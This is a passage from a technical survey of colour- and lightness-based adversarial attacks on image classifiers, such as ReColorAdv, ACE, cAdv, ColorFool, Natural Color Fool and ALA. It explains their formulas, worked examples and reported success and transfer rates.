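A grass-green pixel with red, green and blue values of (64, 160, 40) has a hue of 0.30, a saturation of 0.75 and a value of 160. With $\delta_H=0.5$ and $\delta_S=-0.25$, the hue becomes 0.80 and the saturation 0.50. Converting back gives (144, 80, 160), a muted purple. The blue value rises by 120 levels, fifteen times the common noise bound of 8/255, and every other pixel of that green changes in the same way.

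Hosseini and Poovendran found the two numbers by random trial. On trial $i$, counting from 0 and with a limit of $N=1000$ trials, they drew

$$\delta_H\sim U(0,1),\qquad \delta_S\sim U\!\left(-\tfrac{i}{N},\,\tfrac{i}{N}\right)$$

and stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer. The opening trial therefore changes only the hue, and large saturation shifts become possible only if the search goes on for long. The search needs only the predicted label, so it works as a black-box attack.

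On CIFAR-10, the search reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard image classifier, from 93.6 to 5.7 percent. It made up to 1,000 attempts per image, and one success was enough to count the image as misclassified. A single random hue shift fooled the network on only a little over 14 percent of images. The late trials also allowed saturation shifts large enough to leave a picture almost grey or garishly bright, and some of the images that fooled the network may look like that.

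Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked the model that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against bounded noise. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 8.4 percent, almost as low as the ordinary network's. Causing a particular wrong classification was harder. They succeeded 35.4 percent of the time, which is a fair result for a search over two numbers.

They used one shift for the whole image because random changes to each pixel's hue and saturation produced visible noise. A shared shift mostly avoids this, except in greys. The pixels (128, 127, 127) and (127, 128, 127) look identical, but the first has the hue of pure red and the second has the hue of pure green. Adding 0.3 to the saturation turns them into (128, 89, 89) and (89, 128, 89). A large increase in saturation can therefore turn the faint grain of a grey wall into red and green speckle.

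### ReColorAdv and the functional threat model

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. Laidlaw and Feizi contrast the usual additive model, in which every value gets its own change, with a functional one, in which a single function changes them all:

$$\text{additive: } (x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)$$

$$\text{functional: } (x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

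In their colour attack, ReColorAdv, each $x_i$ is the full colour of one pixel, so pixels with the same colour in the original still share a colour afterwards. Hosseini and Poovendran's shift and a photographic negative, where $f(x)=1-x$, are both special cases. ReColorAdv adds a function that can change reds and greens differently and that gradient descent can adjust.

The function is stored as a table. Imagine all colours as points in a cube whose three axes are the colour channels, with a regular grid of points $g_j$ inside it. The attack keeps a new colour $\theta_j$ for each grid point and fills in the rest by trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the eight grid points around a colour:

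$$f(c)=\sum_j w_j(c)\,\theta_j,\qquad w_j(c)=\prod_{k=1}^{3}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{|c_k-g_{j,k}|}{h_k}\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the grid spacing along channel $k$. A colour at the centre of a grid cell is mapped to the plain average of the eight colours stored at the cell's corners. For a colour close to one corner, the colour stored there gets most of the weight.

The attack starts from the map that changes nothing and lowers the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, together with a penalty on maps that send similar colours in different directions. By the chain rule, the gradient for one stored colour is

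$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}=\sum_{p} w_j(x_p)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x_p}$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels and $\tilde x_p$ is the new colour of pixel $p$. The contributions of all pixels of similar colour are added together. If half the pixels in a blue wall would hurt the classifier most by turning redder and the other half by turning greener, their contributions largely cancel, whereas a pixel-by-pixel attack would use both. Laidlaw and Feizi ran 300 steps of this search and kept the result with the lowest loss.

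After each step, the attack clips the stored colours to keep each one within a set limit of its original. In RGB the limit is 0.1 of each channel's range, or about 25 levels, which is about three times the usual 8/255. Because it has a limit, ReColorAdv is unrestricted only in a loose sense. In LUV the limit is 0.06 of each range, which is 6 units of lightness. The paper gives the limit for the two colour channels as 3 units, but its conversion formula scales a range of 200 units to 1, which makes the limit 12.

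Distances in LUV roughly match visible differences, so a fixed limit on colour change works better there than in RGB, where the same limit can allow a glaring change to one colour and a barely visible change to another. LUV also allows a coarser grid for lightness than for colour. With a fine lightness grid, the attack sometimes recoloured light and dark shades of one hue quite differently. A white car, for example, could turn green in its light parts and purple in its dark ones. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore used 16 grid points for lightness and 32 for each colour channel.

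The LUV version was also the stronger attack. It reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 92.2 to 3.0 percent, while the RGB version reduced it to 5.9 percent.

### Combining the colour map with other attacks

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with noise bounded at 8/255 and with a spatial attack that moves pixels slightly along a smooth flow, optimising the parts together. They tested the combinations on classifiers they had adversarially trained on particular attacks, and on one trained with TRADES, a method designed for bounded noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

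| Classifier | No attack | ReColorAdv | Noise | ReColorAdv and noise | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Trained on noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Trained on all three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

On its own, ReColorAdv was weaker than ordinary noise against every classifier in the table. Training on noise protected slightly better against ReColorAdv than training on ReColorAdv did. A noise-trained model did far worse under the hue shift, keeping only 8.4 percent accuracy. The networks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the most likely reason for the gap is that only ReColorAdv limits how far colours can change.

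ReColorAdv did most damage when added to the noise, reducing the TRADES model's accuracy from 53.6 percent under noise alone to 22.0 percent. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such a combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. For example, suppose every pixel of a grey picture has the value 200, the colour map may darken the picture by up to 10 percent, and the noise may change any pixel by up to 8 levels. An attacker can darken everything to 180 and then raise one pixel to 188. The noise alone could not produce this image because it cannot lower a pixel by 20 levels, and neither could the colour map, which gives equal pixels equal values.

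These accuracies are upper limits, as they were for the purifiers. With 100 steps instead of 300, the TRADES model's accuracy under the three attacks together was 8.1 percent.

### Curves from photo editing

Photo-editing programs let users adjust a picture by bending a curve that gives every value in a colour channel a new value. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack known as ACE. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and draws a straight line in each. For a value $x$ in piece $k$,

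$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k,\qquad 0\le\theta_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i\theta_i=1$$

Each $\theta_i$ is how much the curve rises across piece $i$. When all of them equal $1/K$, the curve is a straight diagonal and the picture does not change. The attack starts there and adjusts the $\theta_i$ by gradient descent on the margin loss, with a penalty for moving far from $1/K$.

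The same grass-green pixel, (64, 160, 40), shows how this works with four pieces. Let the green curve have rises of 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. The green value is 160/255, or 0.627, which lies in the third piece, so the new value is

$$0.20+0.20+(4\times0.627-2)\times0.30=0.553$$

or 141 levels. If the red curve has rises of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, the red value goes from 64 to 102. With the blue curve left straight, the pixel becomes (102, 141, 40), an olive green such as grass might have in late summer.

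Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces per curve, so three separate curves take 192 numbers. Random trials were enough for Hosseini and Poovendran's two numbers, but they work badly for this many. Adding pieces made Zhao and colleagues' attack more successful when they used gradient descent, but less successful when they replaced it with random search over the same curves.

ACE fooled Inception v3 on 93.2 percent of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The same recoloured images fooled the much older AlexNet 41 percent of the time, but three more modern networks only 12 to 16 percent.

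*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) compared optimised colour curves with two popular Instagram filters. The filters reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.1 percent to 86.2 and 87.8 percent. Curves optimised against the classifier and steered towards the same two looks reduced it to 8.7 and 8.5 percent. The errors therefore came mostly from the search for a harmful curve rather than from the unusual colours.

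### How much freedom the joint map adds

ACE computes the new red value from the old red value alone, while ReColorAdv uses all three channels. Suppose an attacker wants to turn the green pixel above into the purple (144, 80, 160) that the hue shift produced. The blue curve must then raise 40 to 160. Because a curve in ACE never falls, every blue value above 40 ends up at 160 or more. Similarly, the green curve must send every value below 160 to 80 or less, and the red curve must send every value above 64 to 144 or more. A mid-grey road at (128, 128, 128) would then have at least 144 red, at most 80 green and at least 160 blue, so it would turn purple along with the grass. A map that uses all three channels, as in ReColorAdv, could recolour the grass and leave the road grey if its bound were wide enough.

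This extra freedom did not make the attack much stronger. Laidlaw and Feizi ran a version of ReColorAdv with a separate function for each channel. In RGB, the undefended classifier kept 9.3 percent accuracy against the separate functions and 8.2 percent against the joint map. The difference was larger in LUV, at 8.4 percent for the separate functions and 4.4 percent for the joint map, but the separate functions still fooled the classifier on most images.

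Zhao and colleagues report that ACE outperformed ReColorAdv, though much of its lead came from making larger changes. At ReColorAdv's published setting, its images had an average L2 distance of about 19 from the originals, compared with 41 for ACE. With a looser bound, ReColorAdv's distance rose to 48, and 15.6 percent of its images transferred to ResNet-50, compared with 16.4 percent for ACE. Even at the published setting, ReColorAdv changed at least one RGB value per image by 64 levels on average, so a bound that looks small in LUV can allow large changes in RGB.

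Zhao and colleagues describe ACE's adjustments as smooth and ReColorAdv's as more local, sometimes with patches of odd colour. Viewers, unlike the researchers, preferred ReColorAdv. When Zhao and colleagues later tuned ReColorAdv and a revised version of their own filter to transfer about equally well, people chose the ReColorAdv image as the more acceptable one to share 67.1 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ReColorAdv's tighter limits on colour than on lightness. But if the program follows Laidlaw and Feizi's conversion formula, the limits are looser on colour. A likelier reason is that a local map can leave most of the picture close to its original colours.

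### Why the change is coherent and where it looks wrong

These attacks change all pixels of the same colour in the same way, so an evenly coloured wall changes by a single amount and cannot gain a checkerboard pattern. Averaging and JPEG leave such a uniform change almost untouched. ACE's curves never decrease, so a median filter on each channel does not remove their change either.

Real walls vary slightly from pixel to pixel, so coherence also depends on how steep the map is. Within piece $k$ of the curve, ACE multiplies these small differences by the slope, $K\theta_k$. The red curve in the example has a slope of 1.6 in its darkest piece, so it makes the red channel's grain there 1.6 times as strong. Where the slope is below 1, the grain becomes fainter.

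With two numbers, or even 192, an attacker has too few settings to adjust pixels individually. By contrast, ReColorAdv's LUV grid has 16,384 points with three numbers each, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. When nearly every pixel in a small image has its own colour, requiring equal colours to stay equal rules out very few changes. The changes are then coherent mainly because neighbouring grid points share pixels and because of the smoothness penalty. The rule restricts the attacker much more in a large photograph with broad areas of similar colour.

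Shifting every hue in an image by the same amount is a coherent change, but it can still produce absurd colours. For example, a hue shift of 0.67 turns a red car blue, which is an ordinary colour for a car, but it also turns the grass pinkish red and moves a blue sky from a hue of 0.58 to 0.25, a yellowish green. A shift of 0.22 would turn a river of the same blue to purple. Laidlaw and Feizi saw green skies and purple fields among Hosseini and Poovendran's images, and Shamsabadi and colleagues note that even small shifts of hue and saturation can look clearly unnatural.

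A larger human study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), supports this criticism. Its 346 participants rated how modified various images looked. An attack counted as imperceptible only if its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs. All three colour attacks in the study failed, including the hue and saturation shift. This test is stricter than Hosseini and Poovendran's, which required only that a person still recognise the object.

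ACE and ReColorAdv can avoid some of these results by keeping changes small or limiting them to certain colours. In both, a pixel's new colour depends only on its old colour, so neither can turn a blue car purple without also changing a sky of the same blue.

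## Recolouring guided by the content of the image

An umbrella can be almost any colour, while a road is nearly always grey. An attacker who knows this could turn a grey umbrella red and leave the grey road behind it unchanged. No colour map can do this. Between 2019 and 2022, three groups of researchers tried to build such knowledge into an attack. They drew it from a network that colours black-and-white photographs, a set of rules for sky, water and plants, and a library of colours from real scenes.

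### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

A colourisation network learns to add plausible colours to greyscale photographs. Anand Bhattad and colleagues turned one into an attack called cAdv in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. They keep a photograph's lightness, discard its colour channels, a and b, and have the network recolour it so that a classifier mislabels it. The network $\mathcal C$ takes the lightness $X_L$, a few colour hints $X_{ab}$, and a mask $M$ that marks where the hints belong. Normally a person supplies the hints, such as a dab of red on a car.

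An attacker can change either the network's weights $\theta$ or its hints and mask. With a classifier $\mathcal F$, a target class $t$ and cross-entropy loss $J$, the two options are

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta} J\big(\mathcal F(\mathcal C(X_L,X_{ab},M;\theta)),t\big)$$

$$M^*,X_{ab}^*=\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(\mathcal F(\mathcal C(X_L,X_{ab},M;\theta)),t\big)$$

Changing the weights made the optimisation easier, but the network then no longer produced realistic colours. A green tint spread over the whole picture when the target class was a golf cart, and a grey road turned blue when the target was a tench, a kind of fish. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifier associated golf carts with grass and tench with water.

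Changing only the hints and mask leaves the trained network intact, so it still produces smooth colours that follow the outlines of objects. The results looked natural, and the researchers used this version for their main experiments.

They also wanted the attack to leave alone anything with an obvious colour. To find such areas, they blur the a and b channels slightly and sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour. For every pixel, the network also gives a probability $p_c$ for each possible colour $c$, and the entropy of these probabilities shows how undecided it is:

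$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy is 0.33 if the network gives grey a probability of 0.9 and one other colour 0.1, and 2.30 if it gives ten colours equal probability. The attack takes its starting hints from the photograph's own colours in the $k$ clusters with the lowest average entropy. A road therefore tends to start with grey hints, and a colourful umbrella with none.

Four clusters and 50 hints worked best. Fewer hints allowed more varied but odder colours. With 500 hints the colours became unrealistic again, because the search could not easily fool the classifier and match so many hints at once.

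cAdv constrains low-entropy clusters to keep their colours, but less strictly than Yuan and colleagues say, because the search can alter its initial hints. The constraint is also imprecise because the clusters depend only on colour. A grey umbrella and a grey road fall into the same cluster, and hints may land on both.

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on images from ten ImageNet classes that the classifier had labelled correctly. It produced the chosen wrong class 99.7 to 100 percent of the time on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. When they ran Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue and saturation search on ImageNet, it produced the chosen class only 1.2 percent of the time. cAdv's changes were large. With the preferred settings, the most altered value in an image moved by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 114 levels.

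cAdv transferred between the three networks 18 to 31 percent of the time. Two noise attacks made against ResNet-50 transferred to the other two networks 11 to 17 percent of the time. Bhattad and colleagues report that transfer falls as the hints cover more clusters. Their figures for the deeper ResNet-152 are less regular, at 12.1 percent with one cluster, 17.4 with two, 14.1 with four and 6.5 with eight. Transfer was still much lower when the hints covered all eight clusters.

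They offer one explanation for the attack's strength but did not test it. In natural photographs, a change of colour usually comes with a change of lightness. Because cAdv keeps the lightness, a new patch of colour can have an edge in a and b but none in L, a pattern that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. This explanation would also apply to any other attack that changes only a and b.

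The method also works on other kinds of model. By changing the loss, Bhattad and colleagues made an image-captioning model write "cat sitting" where it had written "stop sign".

### ColorFool: colour ranges for a few kinds of region

cAdv needs the classifier's gradients, which a real attacker often lacks. ColorFool, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, needs only the predicted label. A segmentation network first divides the photograph into regions and assigns each one of 150 types. The attack then treats four categories with care, because people would notice odd colours in them: people, vegetation, sky and water.

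For each of these regions $S_k$, the attack draws two random numbers and shifts the region's colour in Lab:

$$\dot S_k=\gamma(S_k)+\alpha\,[0,\;N_k^a,\;N_k^b]^T,\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{N}$$

Here $\gamma$ converts RGB values to Lab, $n$ is the number of the current trial, and $N$ is the maximum number of trials. The zero leaves lightness unchanged. The factor $\alpha$ makes the change grow from one trial to the next. When $n$ is a tenth of $N$, a draw of −60 shifts a region's colour by only 6 units.

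For people, both shifts are zero. For the rest, the permitted shifts depend on the region's lowest value $l$ and highest value $u$ in each channel:

| Region | Shift in a (green to red) | Shift in b (blue to yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | $-128-l^a$ to $-u^a$ | $-l^b$ to $127-u^b$ |
| Sky and water | $-128-l^a$ to $-u^a$ | $-128-l^b$ to $-u^b$ |

The largest shift in $a$ allowed for a sky is $-u^a$, which brings the $a$ value of its reddest pixel to zero. At full strength, therefore, no part of the sky can be on the red side of $a$ or the yellow side of $b$. Vegetation likewise stays on the green side of $a$ and the yellow side of $b$.

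These ranges are broad enough to include colours that few skies have. A sky of lightness 75 with $a=-40$ and $b=0$ satisfies the rule, but it is turquoise, about (76, 204, 183) in RGB. The rule also excludes colours that real skies have. If a sunset's b values run from 10 to 50, the smallest permitted full shift is −50, which removes all the yellow and orange.

All other regions can shift by −127 to 128 in either channel. In the published formula these shifts are not indexed by region, so a chair and the wall behind it shift by the same amount. After each trial, the attack converts the image back to RGB, rounds the values to integers and runs the classifier on it. The attack stops at the first misclassification.

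The results depend on how accurately the segmentation network labels the image. Suppose it labels the far half of a grey-blue sea as sky, so that the two halves get separate random shifts. If every pixel in both regions already has $a$ and $b$ at or below zero, the shift could be $(-60, 0)$ for the near half and $(0,-60)$ for the far half. Halfway through the trials, a sea pixel at $(60,-5,-15)$ becomes $(60,-35,-15)$ in the near half, which is teal, and $(60,-5,-45)$ in the far half, which is bright blue. Both colours suit water, but there is a visible line across the sea where the network placed the border between the regions. If the network had labelled a strip of the sea as sand, that strip could turn pink.

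Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of images made against the network in the first column.

| Made against | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ResNet-18 | Tested on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.3 | 93.4 | 54.3 |
| AlexNet | 11.4 | 14.7 | 99.5 |

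Images made against ResNet-50 often fool AlexNet, but the reverse is rare. This fits the way the search works, starting with mild changes and stopping as soon as one succeeds. Images made against a weak network like AlexNet therefore tend to be only mildly altered, and a stronger network can still classify them correctly.

The colour rules weaken the attack only a little. A version without them fooled ResNet-50 94.8 percent of the time, and its images transferred to ResNet-18 36.2 percent of the time. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation search did slightly worse than ColorFool on ResNet-50, at 88.9 percent, but its images transferred to ResNet-18 far more often, at 54.0 percent. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this better transfer to the search's large changes across the whole picture, including parts that matter to both classifiers and people.

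Because ColorFool relies on random draws, it was also run 500 times on each of 13 photographs. For each photograph, most of the runs that fooled the network produced the same wrong class. When every run on a photograph succeeded, ColorFool usually needed few trials.

### ColorFool among other black-box attacks

In *Back in Black*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues (2021) compared 20 black-box attacks using published figures. They list ColorFool at 22.3 percent on ImageNet and 41.5 percent on CIFAR-10, both against ResNet-50, and single it out as performing "relatively poorly". They suggest that a version that can query the classifier might do better.

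These are the original paper's transfer rates from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, so the survey adds no new evidence about the attack. ColorFool itself queries a classifier after every trial, and it succeeded 91.7 percent of the time when that classifier was ResNet-50. This rate is the right one to compare with the query-based attacks in the survey.

Even so, some bounded attacks did better. RayS, which also uses only the predicted label, succeeded on ResNet-50 99.8 percent of the time with an average of 574 queries, while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recolouring therefore has no clear advantage in success rate against an undefended classifier that can be queried.

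Mahmood and colleagues warn against comparing such rates directly. They describe each experiment by three conditions: whether the classifier must give a wrong answer, whether the number of queries is limited, and whether the distance from the original is limited. Two rates are comparable only if the same conditions applied to both. Only the first applies to ColorFool, and the scheme does not include a requirement that the picture look natural.

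### Natural Color Fool: borrowing colours from real scenes

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks restricted colour changes too much in order to keep their images natural. ReColorAdv allows only small changes, cAdv protects some colours, and ColorFool relies on its designers' intuition about which regions matter. Their own attack, Natural Color Fool (NCF), permits any colours that occur together on real objects of the same kind.

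The colours come from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every region has a label. For each of 150 types of object, Yuan and colleagues group the examples into 20 colour styles and keep one example of each, which gives a library of 3,000 colour distributions.

To attack a photograph, NCF uses a segmentation network to find the types of object in it and randomly draws a colour distribution for each type. It then mixes these distributions in proportion to the area each type covers to get a target distribution $H$ for the whole photograph.

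The next step is to give the photograph the same colour statistics as the target. In Lab, the photograph has a mean colour $\mu_x$ and a $3\times3$ covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, which records how much the three channels vary and how they vary together. The target has $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$. NCF gives each pixel colour $x$ the new colour

$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad\text{where}\quad T\Sigma_xT^\top=\Sigma_H$$

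Many matrices $T$ satisfy the second equation. If the target has the same covariance as the photograph, for example, one solution is to change nothing and another is to reverse every difference from the mean, which gives something like a photographic negative. NCF takes its matrix from the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

$$T=\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

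The matrix $T$ satisfies $T\Sigma_xT^\top = \Sigma_H$. Of all the matrices that do this, $T$ changes the pixels' colours least, measured by the average squared distance. When the two covariances are equal, $T$ is the identity matrix, so it does not produce the negative.

So far NCF has used no information from a classifier. It now makes 50 target distributions in this way and keeps the one that gives the highest margin loss on a substitute model. A gradient search of 15 steps then adjusts the matrix further:

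$$\max_{T'}\ \mathcal L\big(\mathcal F_\phi(T'(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|T-T'\|_\infty\le 0.2$$

Here $\mathcal F_\phi$ is the substitute and $y$ is the true label. The limit applies to each entry of the matrix, so for a pixel that differs from the mean by 20 units in L, 10 in a and 30 in b, the search can move each channel by up to $0.2\times60=12$ units. NCF repeats the whole procedure ten times with new random draws and keeps the most damaging result.

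### One map for the whole picture

In NCF's published formula, $T$ is the same for every pixel, and the image's segments affect only the mixture from which NCF calculates the target. NCF is therefore a colour map and, like those in the previous section, cannot treat two objects of the same colour differently. Fazlija and colleagues, who included NCF and cAdv in their human study, instead describe NCF as colouring different segments according to realistic distributions.

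It also gives no guarantee that each object receives the colours drawn for it. Take the b channel alone, in a picture that is half blue sky at −30 and half grass at 30. Suppose NCF draws a sunset for the sky, with a b value of 40, and darker grass at 20. The photograph's b channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 30, while the target has mean 30 and standard deviation 10. The map is then

$$b'=30+\tfrac13\,b$$

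This sends the sky to 20 and the grass to 40, so each gets the value meant for the other. The picture as a whole has realistic colour statistics, but no rule ensures that the sky does.

With a single map, a segmentation error can only change the proportions of the mixture, so it cannot leave a line across a sea. This probably explains why NCF's success rate depended little on the segmentation network. Yuan and colleagues tried three segmenters, and their images made against ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 between 68.0 and 72.1 percent of the time.

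### How well Natural Color Fool transfers

Yuan and colleagues compared six colour attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table gives error rates in percent for images made against ResNet-18. The last column is for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a very different architecture from the other networks.

| Images | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
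| Unaltered | 16.1 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 31.3 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| NCF | 92.9 | 72.1 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

VGG-19 misclassified 72.1 percent of the photographs after NCF altered them, compared with 26.0 to 46.9 percent for the other attacks. It already misclassified 11.4 percent of the unaltered photographs. Assuming those remained wrong after the attack, NCF made VGG-19 misclassify about 69 percent of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, and ColorFool about 19 percent. On DeiT-S, ColorFool and ACE raised the error rate by less than four percentage points.

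NCF was the weakest of the six by a small margin on the network used to make the images. It adjusts only twelve numbers, nine in the matrix and three in the mean, so it cannot adapt to one network as closely as cAdv can. This limit may help its images fool other networks.

Much of its strength comes from the borrowed colours alone. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the attack and measured how often images made against Inception v3 fooled VGG-19:

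| Version of the attack | Error rate of VGG-19 (%) |
|---|---|
| No change to the photographs | 11.4 |
| Random colours from the library | 30.9 |
| The most damaging of 50 random draws | 42.2 |
| The full attack | 57.7 |

Random draws, which no classifier helped choose, account for about two fifths of the total increase. Strong recolouring in general therefore makes VGG-19 less accurate, and the search lowers its accuracy further. The library's size also affects the error rate. Without the library, the attack could only adjust the photograph's original colours slightly, and the error rate was 18.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the library's first 30 types of object.

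NCF did not lead in every case. With images made against Inception v3, the hue and saturation shift fooled the transformer ViT-S 46.6 percent of the time and NCF 45.3 percent. With images made against ViT-S, cAdv fooled DeiT-S 32.8 percent of the time and NCF 25.9 percent. Across the full comparison, the hue and saturation shift came closest to NCF on average, although it uses only two numbers and does not depend on what the picture shows. Large changes seem to matter more for transfer than knowledge of the scene, which mainly helps an attacker make large changes without absurd colours.

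Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. In tests reported in *NatADiff* (2025), a paper on an attack that generates images with a diffusion model, NCF succeeded 50.6 to 74.8 percent of the time on the network it attacked and 11.9 to 37.3 percent on other networks. The paper attributes the weak transfer to NCF's restriction to the colours of one source image. Its own attack transferred much better, but it can generate any picture, which is easier than altering a given photograph. *TRAIL* (2025) also reports better transfer for a diffusion-based attack than for cAdv, ColorFool and NCF.

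### What each attack needs

| Attack | Access to a classifier | Other models and data | Lab channels it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Gradients | Colourisation network | a and b |
| ColorFool | Predicted labels, over many trials | Segmentation network and colour ranges set by hand | a and b |
| NCF | Gradients of a substitute model | Segmentation network and colour library | L, a and b |

ColorFool suits an attacker who can query the target many times but knows nothing else about it. An attacker who cannot query the target needs a substitute model, and NCF was the better choice in that case for most of the networks Yuan and colleagues tested. Of the three methods, only cAdv has published success at causing a wrong classification that the attacker chose. NCF also changes lightness, so its results do not isolate the effect of colour.

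cAdv, ColorFool and NCF all start from a digital file. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that they are unsuitable for physical scenes, because an attacker would have to recolour many separate objects. This is a fair objection to cAdv and ColorFool, but it applies less well to NCF, which recolours everything by one rule. An attacker using NCF would still need a light or filter that reproduces that rule.

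## Changing lightness

ColorFool and cAdv change a photograph's colours and keep its lightness. The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA), which Huang and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in 2023, instead changes how light or dark each pixel is and keeps the two colour channels.

### The case for lightness

Huang and colleagues chose to change lightness because people are used to seeing scenes under different light, and because the change does not alter the shapes or colours of objects. They attribute the classifier's errors to lightness distributions that are rare in its training data.

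The claim about colour is true of hue but less so of vividness. When a lamp dims, the red, green and blue light from an object all fall by the same factor, and with the usual Lab conversion the a and b values shrink along with L. ALA lowers only L. Halving the light on the grass-green pixel from the earlier examples, (64, 160, 40), gives (44, 116, 26). Lowering L to the same level with a and b fixed gives about (0, 119, 0), a purer green than real grass has. The difference disappears for greys, whose a and b are close to zero, so ALA most closely resembles a change of light in scenes with muted colours.

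### How the attack works

ALA converts the photograph to Lab, passes the lightness channel (L) through a curve, recombines it with the original colour channels (a and b), and converts the result to RGB. It then runs the classifier on this image and adjusts the curve by gradient descent.

The curve is the same kind that ACE uses, a chain of straight lines over $T$ equal pieces, but ALA needs only one, for L. For a lightness $x$ in piece $t$,

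$$F_\theta(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\theta_i+\big(Tx-(t-1)\big)\,\theta_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i}$$

The parameter $\theta_i$ sets the slope of piece $i$. Whatever the slopes are, dividing by the sum makes the curve run from 0, the darkest value in the photograph, to 1, the lightest.

Suppose $T=4$ and the slopes are (1, 2, 1, 0.5), which sum to 4.5. A lightness of 0.5 lies at the end of the second piece, so its new value is $(1+2)/4.5=0.667$. A lightness of 0.75 becomes $(1+2+1)/4.5=0.889$. The middle tones become lighter and the light tones move closer together, much as in a slightly overexposed photograph.

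To see what the gradient does, let $c_j(x)$ be the share of piece $j$ that lies below $x$. Differentiating the curve gives

$$\frac{\partial F_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac{c_j(x)-F_\theta(x)}{\sum_i\theta_i}$$

The derivative is normally positive for a pixel lighter than the whole of piece $j$, where $c_j$ is 1, and negative for a pixel darker than the whole piece, where $c_j$ is 0. Raising one slope therefore normally lightens the tones above that piece and darkens the tones below it. If all four slopes are 1 and the attack raises the third to 2, a lightness of 0.5 drops to 0.4 and one of 0.75 rises to 0.8.

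As in ReColorAdv, the gradient for each parameter adds up the contributions of every pixel, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

Huang and colleagues use 64 pieces and 100 steps. The loss is Carlini and Wagner's margin with $\kappa=0.2$, plus a term that discourages flat pieces, which would give many pixels the same lightness. Each step is

$$\theta^{i+1}=\theta^{i}-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

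where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. Because the attack divides $g$ by its own length, every step covers the same distance even where the loss is nearly flat. Spread evenly over 64 slopes, one step changes each of them by about 0.06.

### Curves that reverse light and dark

ALA's curves can fall, unlike ACE's, because Huang and colleagues allow negative slopes. With slopes of (1, 2, −0.5, 1.5), which sum to 4, a lightness of 0.5 becomes $3/4=0.75$ and a lightness of 0.75 becomes $2.5/4=0.625$. A wall that was lighter than the pavement in front of it may therefore become darker than the pavement.

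Huang and colleagues argue that real light can also reverse which areas are brighter, as when a new lamp makes a dark corner brighter than a part of the room that used to be lighter. They add that a viewer without the original has nothing to compare the picture with. They also had a practical reason to allow negative slopes. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 92 percent of images when slopes could be negative, compared with 73 percent when the curves could only rise.

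The comparison with a lamp is only partly right, because a lamp changes which places are lighter than others, while a curve changes which tones are lighter than others, everywhere in the picture at once. If the lightness of a smoothly shaded ball falls from 0.9 on one side through 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.3 on the other, the curve above turns these values into 0.85, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.35. A dark band then appears on the ball with a lighter band beside it, which no ordinary lamp would produce. The bands can be much fainter when the curve has 64 narrow pieces.

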